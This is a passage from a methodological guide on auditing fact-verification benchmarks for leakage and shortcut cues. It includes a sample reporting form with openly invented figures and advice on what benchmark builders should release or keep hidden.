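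After any repair, the auditor should test the benchmark with features that the repair did not use. If the builder pruned with the six surface features, a bag-of-words model and a fine-tuned claim-only model are good choices. The auditor should choose these tests before the pruning starts, because if the builder prunes again after every bad result, the tests become part of the pruning too.

TruthfulQA shows why this is necessary. *Judging by the Cover* cites a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B model that reached 83% on the revised TruthfulQA from the answers alone, compared with 68.9% for the six-feature classifier. Running such a model on the 476 pairs would be a much harder test of the repair than the one that gave an AUC of 0.528.

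A fine-tuned language model can also succeed because it already knows the facts. Brown and colleagues fine-tune and score a text-only model on the test questions by five-fold cross-validation, then subtract its score before fine-tuning to separate knowledge from learned patterns. On VSI-Bench the score rose from 24.7 to 42.7, so the questions contain patterns that a model can learn. On MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge with images, fine-tuning didn't help (34.2 before, 33.6 after). GPT-4o still answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, probably mostly from knowledge.

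The same subtraction would work for claims, with folds that keep each source together.

### A reporting form

A single accuracy figure does not show any of this, so a report should give the audit results next to the score. The form below, for an invented benchmark with 1,000 test claims and a fine-tuned verifier, starts with the overlap for each field.

| Field shared with a training record | Test claims |
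|---|---|
| Claim text, including near-duplicates | 15 (1.5%) |
| Evidence text | 265 (26.5%) |
| Evidence URL | 290 (29.0%) |
| Fact-check article | 40 (4.0%) |
| Any of the above | 300 (30.0%) |
| Publisher | 860 (86.0%) |

The source-disjoint test consists of the 700 claims without a match in the first four fields. They come from 140 source groups of five claims each, and 55% are refuted. All scores except the first use these 700 claims. The margins are 95% intervals that account for the grouping, using the design effect of 2.2 from the earlier example.

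| Measurement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verifier, all 1,000 claims | 81.6% ± 3.6 |
| Verifier, source-disjoint | 78.0% ± 4.6 |
| Verifier, source-disjoint, point-in-time evidence | 74.0% ± 4.8 |
| Majority class | 55.0% |
| Bag of words, claim only | 61.0% |
| Same model trained on evidence only | 58.0% |
| Same model trained on claims only | 67.0% |
| Same model without training or evidence | 64.0% |

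Usmanova and colleagues recommend reporting results for each verdict and an estimate of label quality. With point-in-time evidence, the verifier gets 82% of the refuted claims right but only 64% of the supported ones. When two people relabelled 100 claims, they disputed four verdicts. For a system that searches for its own evidence, Usmanova and colleagues would add a run with the reference evidence to separate search errors from judgement errors.

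A reader can conclude that the verifier is right about 74% of the time, and plausibly between 69% and 79%, on claims about new documents when it can read only what existed at the time. The headline figure of 81.6% doesn't describe that situation. Differences in difficulty and lost evidence may account for part of each drop (3.6 and 4.0 points), so neither is necessarily pure inflation.

The model that scores 74% with the evidence reaches 67% from the claims alone, through cues, memory or both, so the evidence adds about 7 points. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5 (again an invented value), that difference has a margin of plus or minus 5 points. The evidence clearly helps, but it might add as little as 2 points.

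A score reported in this form doesn't show how well the verifier handles unfamiliar publishers, since most of the test claims come from publishers that also appear in the training data. It also doesn't show whether the verifier is better than a rival that scores 76%, which would require comparing the two claim by claim.

### What to release and what to withhold

Other people can repeat the audit only if the builder releases the following:

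- a source-group identifier for every record
- the URLs of the evidence and the fact-check articles
- the dates of claims and evidence, and how the builder found them
- the code for the split and the pruning, with thresholds and random seeds
- the identifiers of all removed records

*Judging by the Cover* comes close to this standard. It releases the pair identifiers, the subsets for different targets and each model's answers, and a single script recreates the 476 pairs exactly. Ovcharov released the filtered set but can't recreate the selection exactly, because the program didn't save the number of hits per question and used a random seed that changes between runs. The questions in Ovcharov's file are also in the order of the source documents, so 74% of the first 2,000 are about administrative law. Anyone who tests a model on only the first part of the file gets a distorted sample. Shuffling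 the records before release would prevent this.

The builder should withhold the verdicts of at least one test part, score submissions on a private server, and limit how many each team can make. The builder must also keep that part's fact-check URLs private, because each leads to a verdict. The builder can instead publish hashes of the normalised evidence URLs. Developers can then compare these with hashes of their own training URLs and remove matches without seeing the test claims.

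Outsiders can't audit a hidden part, so the builder has to check it against all the public parts and publish the overlap counts. HALLMARK's hidden set is an example of what can go unnoticed without this check. Keeping claims hidden also does little against what a model learned about them in pretraining, so the builder needs to keep replacing them with new ones, and can release the verdicts for each old batch after replacing it.
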